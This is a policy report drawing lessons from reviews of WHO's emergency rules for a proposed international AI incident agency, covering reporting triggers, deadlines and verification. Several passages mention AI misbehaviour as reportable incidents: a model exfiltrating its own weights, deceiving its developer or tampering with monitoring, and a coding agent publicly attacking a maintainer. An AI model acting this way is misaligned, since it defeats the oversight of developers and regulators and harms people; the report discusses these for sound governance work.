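# Lessons from Reviews of the World Health Organization's Emergency Response for an International AI Agency

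## The health emergency rules, the panels that reviewed them, and the AI bodies now proposed

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Much of its work is routine, such as setting standards for medicines and advising health ministries. It also runs the world's warning system for outbreaks. Governments report dangerous events to WHO, its staff check the reports and warn other governments, and its head can declare an international emergency. The hardest tests of that system so far have been the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, Ebola in West Africa in 2014–2015, and COVID-19. After each, expert panels examined how WHO and governments had issued warnings, shared information and acted.

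Those reviews now interest people outside health. Politicians, companies and researchers are proposing international bodies to deal with AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its developer's control. Such a body, called an international AI agency here, would receive reports, check them, warn others or coordinate a response. No such agency has yet been through a crisis, but WHO has been through several, with serious failures, and investigators have documented what went wrong.

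### What the health rules require

WHO answers to governments, whose delegates meet once a year as the World Health Assembly. The Assembly adopts WHO's rules and instructs the Director-General, who heads the staff. A smaller Executive Board meets between Assembly meetings. The staff work at the Geneva headquarters and in regional and country offices.

The binding rules on outbreaks are the International Health Regulations (the Regulations). The Assembly adopted a first version in 1969 and asked for a thorough revision in 1995. *Building on the Past* (2021), a staff paper from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, one of the COVID-19 inquiries, credits the 2003 SARS epidemic with giving that revision its momentum. The Assembly adopted the present Regulations in 2005, and they took effect in June 2007.

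According to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page, the regulations bind 196 states, which the legal text calls "States Parties". That is two more than WHO's 194 members, because the Holy See and Liechtenstein accepted the rules without joining the organisation. WHO's membership has recently become less settled. The US health department announced in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) that the country had left on 22 January. Argentina has also given notice, but Health Policy Watch reported in May 2026 that the World Health Assembly had declined to formally recognise its departure. Unlike Argentina, the United States had reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948.

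The full text of the Regulations, with the latest changes marked, is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). In outline, an outbreak passes through five steps:

1. Detect. Each member state must build the capacity to notice and assess dangerous events. It has five years to do so, and can ask for extensions.
2. Notify. When something happens, the government assesses it with a standard decision instrument. If the event may amount to an international emergency, the country's national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
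3. Verify. WHO may also learn of an event from somebody other than the government. It must then ask the government to confirm or explain, and the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours.
4. Declare. The Director-General decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", or international health emergency for short. The definition has two parts: the event endangers other states through the international spread of disease, and it may need a coordinated international response. An Emergency Committee of outside experts gives advice, but the Director-General makes the final decision. The 2024 amendments added a graver category, the "pandemic emergency".
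5. Recommend. With the declaration the Director-General issues temporary recommendations to governments, for example on travellers or cargo. These lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

The first three of these steps put duties on governments, but the last yields only what the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". WHO cannot send inspectors on its own authority. It may offer to help assess an event on site, but the government may decline. The core of the system is therefore governments' duty to inform WHO and answer its questions. Governments have agreed to no similar duty for AI.

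Amendments to the Regulations also take effect in an unusual way. Once the Assembly adopts one, it applies to every member state that does not object in time. Most governments had ten months from WHO's notice to reject the 2024 amendments or enter reservations, and the new text took effect on 19 September 2025. By contrast, the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, is a treaty and binds only the states that ratify it. South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, reported that the United States and a few others rejected the amendments, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty, and called that choice misguided. Even so, in spring 2026 the amended text applied to 182 of the 196 states. Four governments that had rejected an earlier amendment were on a slower timetable, which ran to September 2026. Anyone drafting rules for an AI agency also has to choose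 whether a state's silence counts as consent or refusal. By counting it as consent, the health rules brought in those 182 states within about a year of WHO's notice.

### Who reviewed the responses, and how

The Regulations provide for their own review. The Director-General sets up a Review Committee, chooses its members from a roster of experts, and sets their number and terms. Each government may ask for one expert of its choice to join the roster. Governments, UN agencies and recognised non-governmental organisations may submit memoranda to the committee and, if the chair agrees, speak. The committee decides by majority, and dissenters may attach their own reasons. Nobody may alter its report without its consent, but its conclusions count only as advice to the Director-General, and the rules give it no power to demand documents or testimony.

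Review Committees sat after H1N1, after Ebola and during COVID-19. Other panels worked alongside them. The Independent Panel's secretariat catalogued 16 reviews and reports by other bodies on outbreaks. The table lists the reviews that matter most here, and adds the Independent Panel itself:

| Review | Who chose its members | Who led it | When it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Committee on H1N1 | Director-General, at the Assembly's request | Harvey Fineberg | May 2011 |
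| Ebola Interim Assessment Panel | Director-General | Barbara Stocking | July 2015 |
| Advisory Group on reform of WHO's emergency work | Director-General | David Nabarro | January 2016 |
| Harvard and London School of Hygiene panel on Ebola | The two universities and *The Lancet* | Peter Piot | January 2016 |
| UN High-Level Panel on health crises | UN Secretary-General | Jakaya Kikwete | February 2016 |
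| Review Committee on Ebola | Director-General, at the Assembly's request | Didier Houssin | May 2016 |
| Independent Panel on COVID-19 | Two co-chairs, whom the Director-General had appointed | Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf | May 2021 |
| Review Committee on COVID-19 | Director-General, at the Assembly's request | Lothar Wieler | May 2021 |
| Oversight committee of WHO's emergencies programme | Director-General | Felicity Harvey (in 2020) | Repeatedly since 2016 |

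Fineberg's committee had to assess how the Regulations had worked, how the world and WHO had responded to H1N1, and what lessons to draw. The Director-General had selected the committee's experts, so they were judging, among other things, her handling of the pandemic. They found shortcomings at WHO and no evidence of malfeasance. That verdict may well be right, but the appointment procedure gives a suspicious reader no extra reason to believe it.

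After Ebola, Stocking's panel of six did the most to gather evidence first-hand, visiting the field and holding interviews as well as meetings. Nabarro's group advised on the redesign of WHO's emergency work. Its 20 members came from UN agencies, governments, foundations, universities and aid organisations, and met partly by telephone. Nabarro had been the UN's special envoy on Ebola, so he was helping to repair a system in which he had recently held a senior post. Houssin's committee focused on the Regulations and what had become of earlier committees' advice.

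The panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine was independent of WHO, but it heard too little from the people harmed by the failure it reviewed. Its 20 members came mainly from leading British and American institutions, and the Independent Panel's secretariat remarked that hardly any experts from the affected West African countries took part directly.

The review arrangements for COVID-19 were the most elaborate. In May 2020, the Assembly asked the Director-General to start an impartial, independent and comprehensive review. That request led to two new bodies, and a standing one was already at work.

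The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response had the broadest brief, covering governments and the whole international system as well as WHO. The Director-General appointed only its co-chairs, Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. They chose the other 11 members, wrote the terms of reference and recruited their own secretariat. This gave the panel some independence from the Director-General, whose organization it would judge. According to the panel's main report, *COVID-19* (2021), its members and staff read the literature, commissioned papers, interviewed officials and experts, held 15 expert round tables, listened to front-line workers and received more than 90 written submissions. They also requested information from WHO through a special repository and compared how 28 countries had responded.

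All of this evidence depended on people's willingness to talk or hand over documents. The panel also had only about eight months between the announcement of its membership and its report, while the pandemic was still killing more than 10,000 people a day. It said it did not aim to assign blame, which probably helped it get cooperation from governments. As a result, its report is a good guide to where time was lost but a poor guide to who should be held responsible. Some members had also held office in the system under review, including a former health secretary of India and Zhong Nanshan, who had advised the Chinese government on its response.

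The Review Committee under Wieler, then head of Germany's public health institute, also began work in September 2020. It had the narrower task of establishing how the Regulations had functioned during COVID-19 and whether anyone had carried out earlier committees' recommendations. Its chair said in November 2020 that it had 21 members (WHO, 2020), but the final number was 20. The committee held almost 100 interviews and, according to *Functioning of the International Health Regulations during COVID-19* (Okwo-Bele, 2021), made 40 recommendations in ten areas. Okwo-Bele, a committee member, stressed that its findings differed from much of the public criticism of the Regulations.

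According to the member list in WHO's *Review Committee on the Functioning of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, several members held posts in national health ministries or public health institutes, in countries including Oman, Norway, Japan and the United Kingdom. One was a former director of China's institute for viral diseases, and another was a retired department head from WHO headquarters. People with such careers know how a national focal point responds when a strange laboratory result comes in at night. They are also less likely than outsiders to conclude that governments cannot be trusted to handle such reports.

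The third body was the Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee, a permanent committee that has monitored WHO's emergencies programme since 2016. It had eight members in 2017 and six in 2020, by which time it had sent eight reports to WHO's governing bodies, two of them on COVID-19. Unlike a panel that dissolves when it publishes its report, the committee can return to a problem and ask what WHO has done about it. But the people who review and run WHO's emergency work form a small group. Precious Matsoso, who chaired the committee in 2017, later sat on the Independent Panel. Michael Ryan, a member in 2017, went on to run the programme that the committee oversees.

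None of this is evidence that anyone distorted a finding. Few people understand outbreak response well, and most of them have worked for a health ministry, for WHO or for both. An AI agency would find it even harder to recruit independent experts, because many of the people who know the most capable systems from the inside work, or have worked, for the frontier developers, the companies that build them. Barring all of them from a review would leave it short of expertise, so the drafters of the rules would instead have to decide who appoints the reviewers, what they must disclose and whether they can compel evidence.

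### The AI bodies that exist or are on the table

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), written for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, surveys the many international initiatives on AI. Most of its contributors came from Chinese companies, universities and state bodies. The paper also advocates a system with the United Nations at its centre.

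The UN General Assembly has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel resembles the UN's climate panel more than WHO. Its members summarise the evidence once a year, and under its founding resolution the summary should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue is a forum in which governments and others discuss AI governance. A General Assembly resolution cannot by itself oblige a government to report anything to either body.

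Other bodies do technical work. The United States promoted an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which government institutes that test AI models can jointly test the most advanced ones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, keeps an AI Incidents Monitor. Using its data, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report about 400 recorded incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor draws on news reports, so part of that rise must reflect growing press attention. It does roughly what WHO does when it scans unofficial sources for signs of an outbreak, but it lacks WHO's next step of putting the report to a government, which has to answer.

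China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. As the name suggests, the stress is on cooperation.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office listed human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use among the compact's subjects in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Both plans touch on functions that WHO has in health. Neither is yet an agreement, and much will depend on whether disclosure becomes mandatory.

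Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Including companies departs from the health model, in which only governments take on duties, but it makes sense for AI because a company will usually know of an incident before its government does. The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

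After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If the channel works, warnings could pass quickly between the countries where most frontier developers are based. Other countries would have no right to receive them, whereas under the Regulations a warning sent to WHO can reach every member state.

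Scholars and developers have proposed stronger institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four possible bodies, one of which would set international safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. In the same year, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* for an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with power to inspect systems and require audits. The IAEA and WHO, the two usual models, differ in when they act. The IAEA sends inspectors to check declared material and facilities, under agreements that states have accepted in advance. WHO mostly waits for news of an event and then asks questions. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore examine developers before anything had gone wrong, rather than starting work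 when an incident came to light, as one modelled on WHO would.

On their published terms, none of the international AI arrangements now in place appears to have WHO's legal powers. No government has to notify any of them of an AI incident within 24 hours or answer their questions about one, and no official has the authority to declare a worldwide AI emergency. The nearest thing to a reporting duty is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

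The Regulations already cover one kind of AI incident, because they define disease "irrespective of origin or source". If somebody used an AI system to design a dangerous pathogen and an outbreak followed, the government concerned would have to notify WHO as it would for a natural outbreak, and report cases, deaths and laboratory results. The Regulations would not oblige the government or the developer to tell anyone which model was used, or whether other people could still use it.

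## Deciding what must be reported, by whom and how fast

Under the Regulations, a government has to tell WHO about an event only if it passes a test in Annex 2, a one-page flowchart officially called the "decision instrument". Much of the trouble with reporting arises because applying the test takes judgement and because the deadline for notifying WHO starts only when officials have finished applying it.

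### The test in Annex 2

An official starts by placing the event in one of three groups:

- Smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, and SARS. A single case is enough, and the government must notify WHO.
- Diseases with a record of spreading fast across borders, such as cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. The official must put these through four questions.
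- Anything else of potential international concern, including events whose cause nobody knows. The same four questions apply.

A government decides whether to notify WHO of an event by answering four questions. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists them as whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO. Otherwise, an official using WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* reaches a box marked "Not notified at this stage", with an instruction to reassess when more information arrives but no date for doing so.

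The pneumonia cluster in Wuhan shows how these rules apply. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices on 30 December 2019 and published a bulletin on 27 cases of unknown origin the next afternoon. By then, commercial sequencing of patients' samples had found signs of a new SARS-like coronavirus. SARS is on the list of diseases that governments must always report, but a SARS-like virus is not, so the answers to the questions determine whether the cluster had to be reported.

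The impact was probably serious, since doctors had enough pneumonia patients to fill a ward and at least one was not responding to the usual treatments. An official could have argued otherwise because nobody had reported a death. The event was unusual because the doctors could not name the cause. The risk of international spread was harder to judge. In one family, a woman had visited the seafood market at the centre of the investigation and her husband and son had not, yet all three had similar chest scans. The panel considered the evidence of human-to-human transmission at that point suggestive but not definitive. To answer the question about travel and trade, officials had to guess how foreign governments would react, and some governments did begin screening arrivals almost as soon as the news broke.

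So an official could have answered yes to two of the questions without knowing whether the virus spread between people, and on a fair reading, China had to notify WHO. WHO did hear of the cluster that day, but from other sources.

The 2024 amendments respond to this case. The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), now lists clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause among the events that officials must assess using the flowchart's questions. This removes one excuse for skipping the assessment, but notification still isn't automatic, because the official must answer yes to two of the questions.

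To check how well the test works, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, applied it to 175 past events, such as new pathogens and new forms of drug resistance. One investigator answered the test's questions using only what people had known at the time. Three experts, who did not see those answers, then judged with hindsight that 46 of the events had mattered internationally. The test had flagged 44 of these, but also 80 of the other 129. The questions about whether an event was serious or unusual were the weakest. On seriousness, the investigator's answer matched the experts' verdict only about half the time, compared with 96% on travel and trade restrictions.

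Edelstein and colleagues accepted the test's false alarms because it missed so few events, at least while few governments used it routinely. False alarms might be a bigger problem for an AI agency. The test flagged 71% of the events in the study. At that rate, the roughly 7,900 AI incidents that the OECD's monitor recorded in 2024 would produce about 15 notifications a day. Many of those incidents are minor, so the true share would be lower, but someone would still have to sort them.

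The investigator in this study also did not have to answer to a trade minister. If the questions work this well without such pressure, late notification probably results from the deadline and the offices that have to meet it, rather than from the questions.

### Two clocks and the gap between them

Under Article 6, countries must notify WHO within 24 hours of the "assessment of public health information", not of the first case or the first laboratory result. The two main COVID-19 reviews appear to contradict each other on how long that assessment may take. The Independent Panel wrote that countries must assess urgent events within 48 hours, whereas the Review Committee found that the assessment has no time limit.

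Each was describing a different part of the text. Slides from PAHO (2023) place the 24 hours in Article 6 and the 48 hours in Annex 1. Annex 1 lists capacities that every member state must build, including the capacity "to assess all reports of urgent events within 48 hours". The 48 hours is therefore a standard for a state's general capacity. A government that has this capacity but takes three weeks to assess one difficult event has not missed the Article 6 deadline, because the 24 hours do not begin until it finishes the assessment.

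A government that wants more time can therefore order more laboratory tests, or it can read "serious" narrowly, record the event as not notified at this stage, and wait. Local officials can also hold a case back, and the national authorities cannot start assessing it until they receive a report. Article 8 covers events on which a government has too little information to complete the flowchart. It used to say that the government "may" keep WHO advised. Since the amendments it says "should", which still does not make it a duty.

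Treaty law requires states to act in good faith, so a government should not keep an assessment open for months. But to prove bad faith, WHO would have to show that officials had reached a conclusion and withheld it, and the evidence would be in the government's own files.

The amendments changed neither the 48-hour standard for assessment nor the 24-hour deadline for notification. A government that meets both will inform WHO within three days of receiving an urgent report, but one that prolongs its assessment has no deadline for informing WHO.

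### Officials who know the rules but cannot use them

The Review Committee on COVID-19 found national focal points that lacked the rank, staff or legal authority to do their job. Earlier committees had raised similar problems. The committee on H1N1 remarked that notification seemed to have "a high threshold in some countries", and the committee on Ebola found that many focal points lacked authority, capacity, training and resources.

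Both remarks appear in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021). The survey ran in October and November 2019, just before the Wuhan cluster came to light, and 121 of 196 focal points answered at least part of it. Of those who responded, 96% said they had the expertise to discuss a notifiable event with WHO, but 41% said that a lack of authority affected how promptly they notified, and over 35% needed officials in other ministries to clear a notification first. Just over 10% had no system to make sure that WHO could reach them at any hour.

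Wilson, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations*, write that clearance can involve other ministries checking the documents for accuracy and other departments weighing the damage that a notification might do. Many of the officials who must approve the notification are unfamiliar with the Regulations.

All this takes time. In the survey, 69% of focal points said they usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28% said they took 48 to 72 hours. By their own account, more than a quarter routinely missed the 24-hour deadline, and some of the others probably did too. Only 5% admitted that they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, and one of them gave "maybe fear of its impact" as a reason. WHO commissioned the survey and sent the first emails about it,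 and 75 focal points did not reply, so the true picture is more likely to be worse than better.

Since the 2024 amendments, each member state must also designate a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations. A senior authority may help a junior focal point be heard, or it may equally become another office that must approve notifications. The new text does not let a focal point notify WHO over another ministry's objection.

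### What AI companies already have to report

The European Union and two American states have written reporting duties for AI companies. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
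| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | The same serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Providers that have signed it, to the AI Office | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
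| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes actual harm such as death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

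The code is voluntary. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show compliance some other way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The same paper describes Chinese guidelines of September 2025 that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

Article 73 has the best-designed deadline of the five. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the incident, even if it is still investigating. Article 6 of the Regulations has no such backstop. The deadlines in the code start when a company learns that its model had a part in the incident, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report.

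The triggers for reporting matter even more than the deadlines. Suppose a frontier model copies itself to a rented server outside its developer's control and hurts nobody. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it has caused harm. The developer would otherwise have to report the escape only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU code probably covers the escape, because its cybersecurity category includes a model exfiltrating its own weights. But the code's five-day deadline is still long, since copying the weights again may take only hours.

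### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Would rules of this kind catch the incidents that matter? Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a test of their own, partly from Annex 2 and from European rules for banks, and walked ten incidents through it. It has eight criteria, which an assessor takes in order:

1. Causation: did an AI system help to cause the event?
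2. Scope: does the law exclude it, as it often excludes military uses?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help somebody with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the assessor escalates without waiting for harm.
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
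5. Harm: has harm of a recognised kind occurred, and is it "severe" or "catastrophic", the levels numbered 4 and 5?
6. Spread: does containing the incident take international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

"Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination. "Alert" means that sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The results were:

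| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made sexualised images of real people, including minors, with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Chatbot users across several companies suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded a cluster of influence campaigns that used generative AI | Escalate |
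| A Russian-linked network of websites seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
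| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to violent conversations by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

These cases have no established correct answers to check the test's results against. The same team built the test, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes, and it concedes that other assessors might have decided differently. The test worked best on sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI cause, such as the espionage campaign.

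In the ricin case, nobody had confirmed that AI played any part, so the case failed the first criterion and was never assessed against the weapons trigger. Under Annex 2, by contrast, an unknown cause is a reason to start asking questions. An AI agency that copied the causation criterion unchanged could dismiss a dangerous event because nobody had yet examined the suspect's chat logs.

The image and psychological-harm cases escalated only because the assessors could group many small harms together. Even so, neither case reached level 4 in any category when the team applied the scale's numerical descriptors. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no method for adding these scores together, so the escalation depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale.

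From this exercise, and from reading the laws as they stood in April 2026, Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that lead to under-detection.

Most reporting triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer may see its model help somebody work on a weapon and be unable to see what that person does next. The paper proposes treating a few named events as Annex 2 treats smallpox, so that companies must report them at once. It reserves this for cases in which there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

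Laws also treat each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour, and an assessor looking at any one of them might have scored it 2 or 3. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) avoids this problem by requiring financial firms to add up computer failures that share a root cause.

Some legal thresholds are hard to apply, such as an "infringement" of fundamental-rights law, which a company cannot easily measure in its own data. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. That threshold is easy to apply, but it would exclude a breach that did less serious harm to 10,000 users. DORA is again the better model because it sets several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

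Finally, the laws cover events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are ongoing. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Treating this as an incident would mean constant reports, while leaving it out would keep the agency from learning of it. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators watch the rate and require a report when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on what they are counting, which they have not yet done.

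These criticisms are based on a reading of the laws. The team applied its own test to the ten incidents but didn't apply the AI Act or SB 53, so it cannot say how many cases either law would miss. The complaint that reporting starts only after harm also applies less to the EU code than to the Act, because the code has a category for cybersecurity breaches.

### When the company knows and the government does not

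In an outbreak, doctors and laboratories see the first cases, and most countries already require them to report certain diseases to health officials. With AI, the first signs usually appear in a developer's own logs. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which developers see nearly all the early signs but have the least incentive to report them, while the authorities who could judge the harm cannot see what caused it. This is a good argument for making reporting compulsory.

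Reporting through governments adds steps. Under SB 53, a company could take up to 15 days to tell California, which would then need to pass the report to the federal government. The federal government could take as long as it liked to assess the event. If the international agency copied Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, it would be notified within 24 hours of that assessment.

Companies would also have the same problem as focal points, which need the trade ministry's approval to report. A safety researcher who finds that a model has tampered with its monitoring may need approval from managers, lawyers and investor relations staff. Drafters could require each frontier developer to name an officer who is allowed to report without approval.

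It is also unclear which government should report an AI incident. Article 6 of the International Health Regulations covers events within a state's own territory, and it is usually clear which country a sick patient is in. But if an American company's model runs on servers in Norway and disables a hospital in Brazil, all three governments could claim the event or disown it. The simplest solution is to require each to report what it knows.

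But company reports will not reveal everything. In the stress test, intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and no amount of data from developers would have shown the pattern.

### Two repairs from other fields

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A state where such an accident happens must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and, directly or through the agency, the countries that the radiation may reach. The duty applies even when a release is only likely, and the state does not get a separate period to assess the event. However, the state still judges for itself whether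 the release could matter to its neighbours.

The evidence that the convention works is thin, partly because serious accidents are rare. One clear test went badly in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source and no government reported a release. In both 1986 and 2017, outsiders learned of the event because radioactive particles drift across borders and instruments can detect them. Stolen model weights leave no such trace, so a government that kept quiet about an AI incident would be less likely to be found out. The convention's wording would therefore probably work less well for AI than it has for reactors.

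Aviation offers a different solution. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, states investigate crashes and serious near misses to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Some countries also let individuals report confidentially. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but United had warned only its own pilots. The US regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and handed it to the space agency NASA the following year, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

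Pilots, controllers and others have since filed well over a million reports, so the promise of protection evidently persuades people to talk. It is harder to show that this has prevented crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, and voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs.

The AI equivalent of the TWA case would be a developer that discovers a way around its safeguards, fixes its own model and leaves its competitors exposed. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses. The EU code does adopt part of the aviation approach. Zhang and colleagues note that reporting a serious incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing. But confidentiality would be harder to achieve than in aviation. One pilot's report is hard to trace among thousands, whereas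 there are only a handful of frontier developers, so rivals could often guess which one had written a report.

### Choices for the drafter

A drafter has to decide what triggers a report. A threshold of proven harm is easy to apply, produces few reports and will meet the least resistance from companies, but reports of stolen weights or an escaped model would come too late. A short list of events that companies must always report would give earlier warning, but it would miss events nobody thought to list. Annex 2 combines a list with general questions, and an AI agency should do the same. Its causation criterion should also count not yet knowing whether AI was involved as a reason to continue the assessment.

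It would be safer to start the reporting clock when a company or government first learns of an event, ask for a provisional report within a day or so, and allow it to correct or withdraw that report later without penalty. Letting officials finish their assessment first would give the agency better information and fewer false alarms, but experience in health suggests that governments will use whatever time the rule allows.

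Reports could go to the agency through governments or directly from companies. Governments will prefer the first route, with good reason, because they can compel a company to answer questions and can protect military or commercial secrets. Direct reporting is faster and does not depend on a ministry's goodwill. If companies had to send the same report to their government and the agency at the same time, the government would keep its other powers but could no longer delay the report. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, would have to agree to this, and they may well refuse.

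Finally, drafters can both punish silence and protect candour by separating two kinds of report. Reporting the listed events should be compulsory, with penalties for a company that hides one. Near misses are better handled as they are in aviation, with confidential reports and no punishment for honest mistakes. Near-miss reports should go to an office with no power to fine or license the companies.

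## Checking reports and warning others without a government's consent

WHO can learn of an outbreak even if the government does not notify it, because it also scans the news and listens to other informants. It learned of the Wuhan cluster this way on 31 December 2019. For the next three weeks, though, it needed Chinese officials to confirm what was happening, hand over laboratory results and let its experts into the city. Officials in China withheld some of this information, but the Regulations and WHO's own caution also caused delays.

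### From the first sample to the first visit

Most of the dates below come from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, whose sources included WHO's internal documents and correspondence.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 December | Doctors in Wuhan sent a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory |
| 28 December | A scientist in Beijing submitted a nearly complete genome of the virus to GenBank, a US-run public database, which did not publish it |
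| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sent its urgent notices to hospitals |
| 31 December | WHO learned of the cluster by three routes |
| 1 January | WHO's regional office asked China for more information |
| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced almost the entire genome |
| 3 January | WHO requested verification, and Chinese officials briefed its Beijing office on 44 cases |
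| 4 January | WHO mentioned the cluster on Twitter and sent China a draft of its notice to governments, asking for "concurrence" |
| 5 January | WHO posted the notice and published its first bulletin on the outbreak; a Shanghai team submitted a complete genome to GenBank |
| 7 January | China's Center for Disease Control had isolated the virus by this date |
| 11 January | The Shanghai team's genome became public |
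| 13 January | Thailand confirmed the first case outside China |
| 15 January | China agreed to a WHO visit to Wuhan |
| 16 January | Chinese officials gave WHO a fuller list of cases; Japan reported its first |
| 20 January | Chinese experts announced on television that the virus was spreading between people |
| 20–21 January | WHO staff visited Wuhan for the first time |

The panel did not know about the GenBank submission of 28 December. A US congressional committee revealed it in January 2024 by releasing documents.

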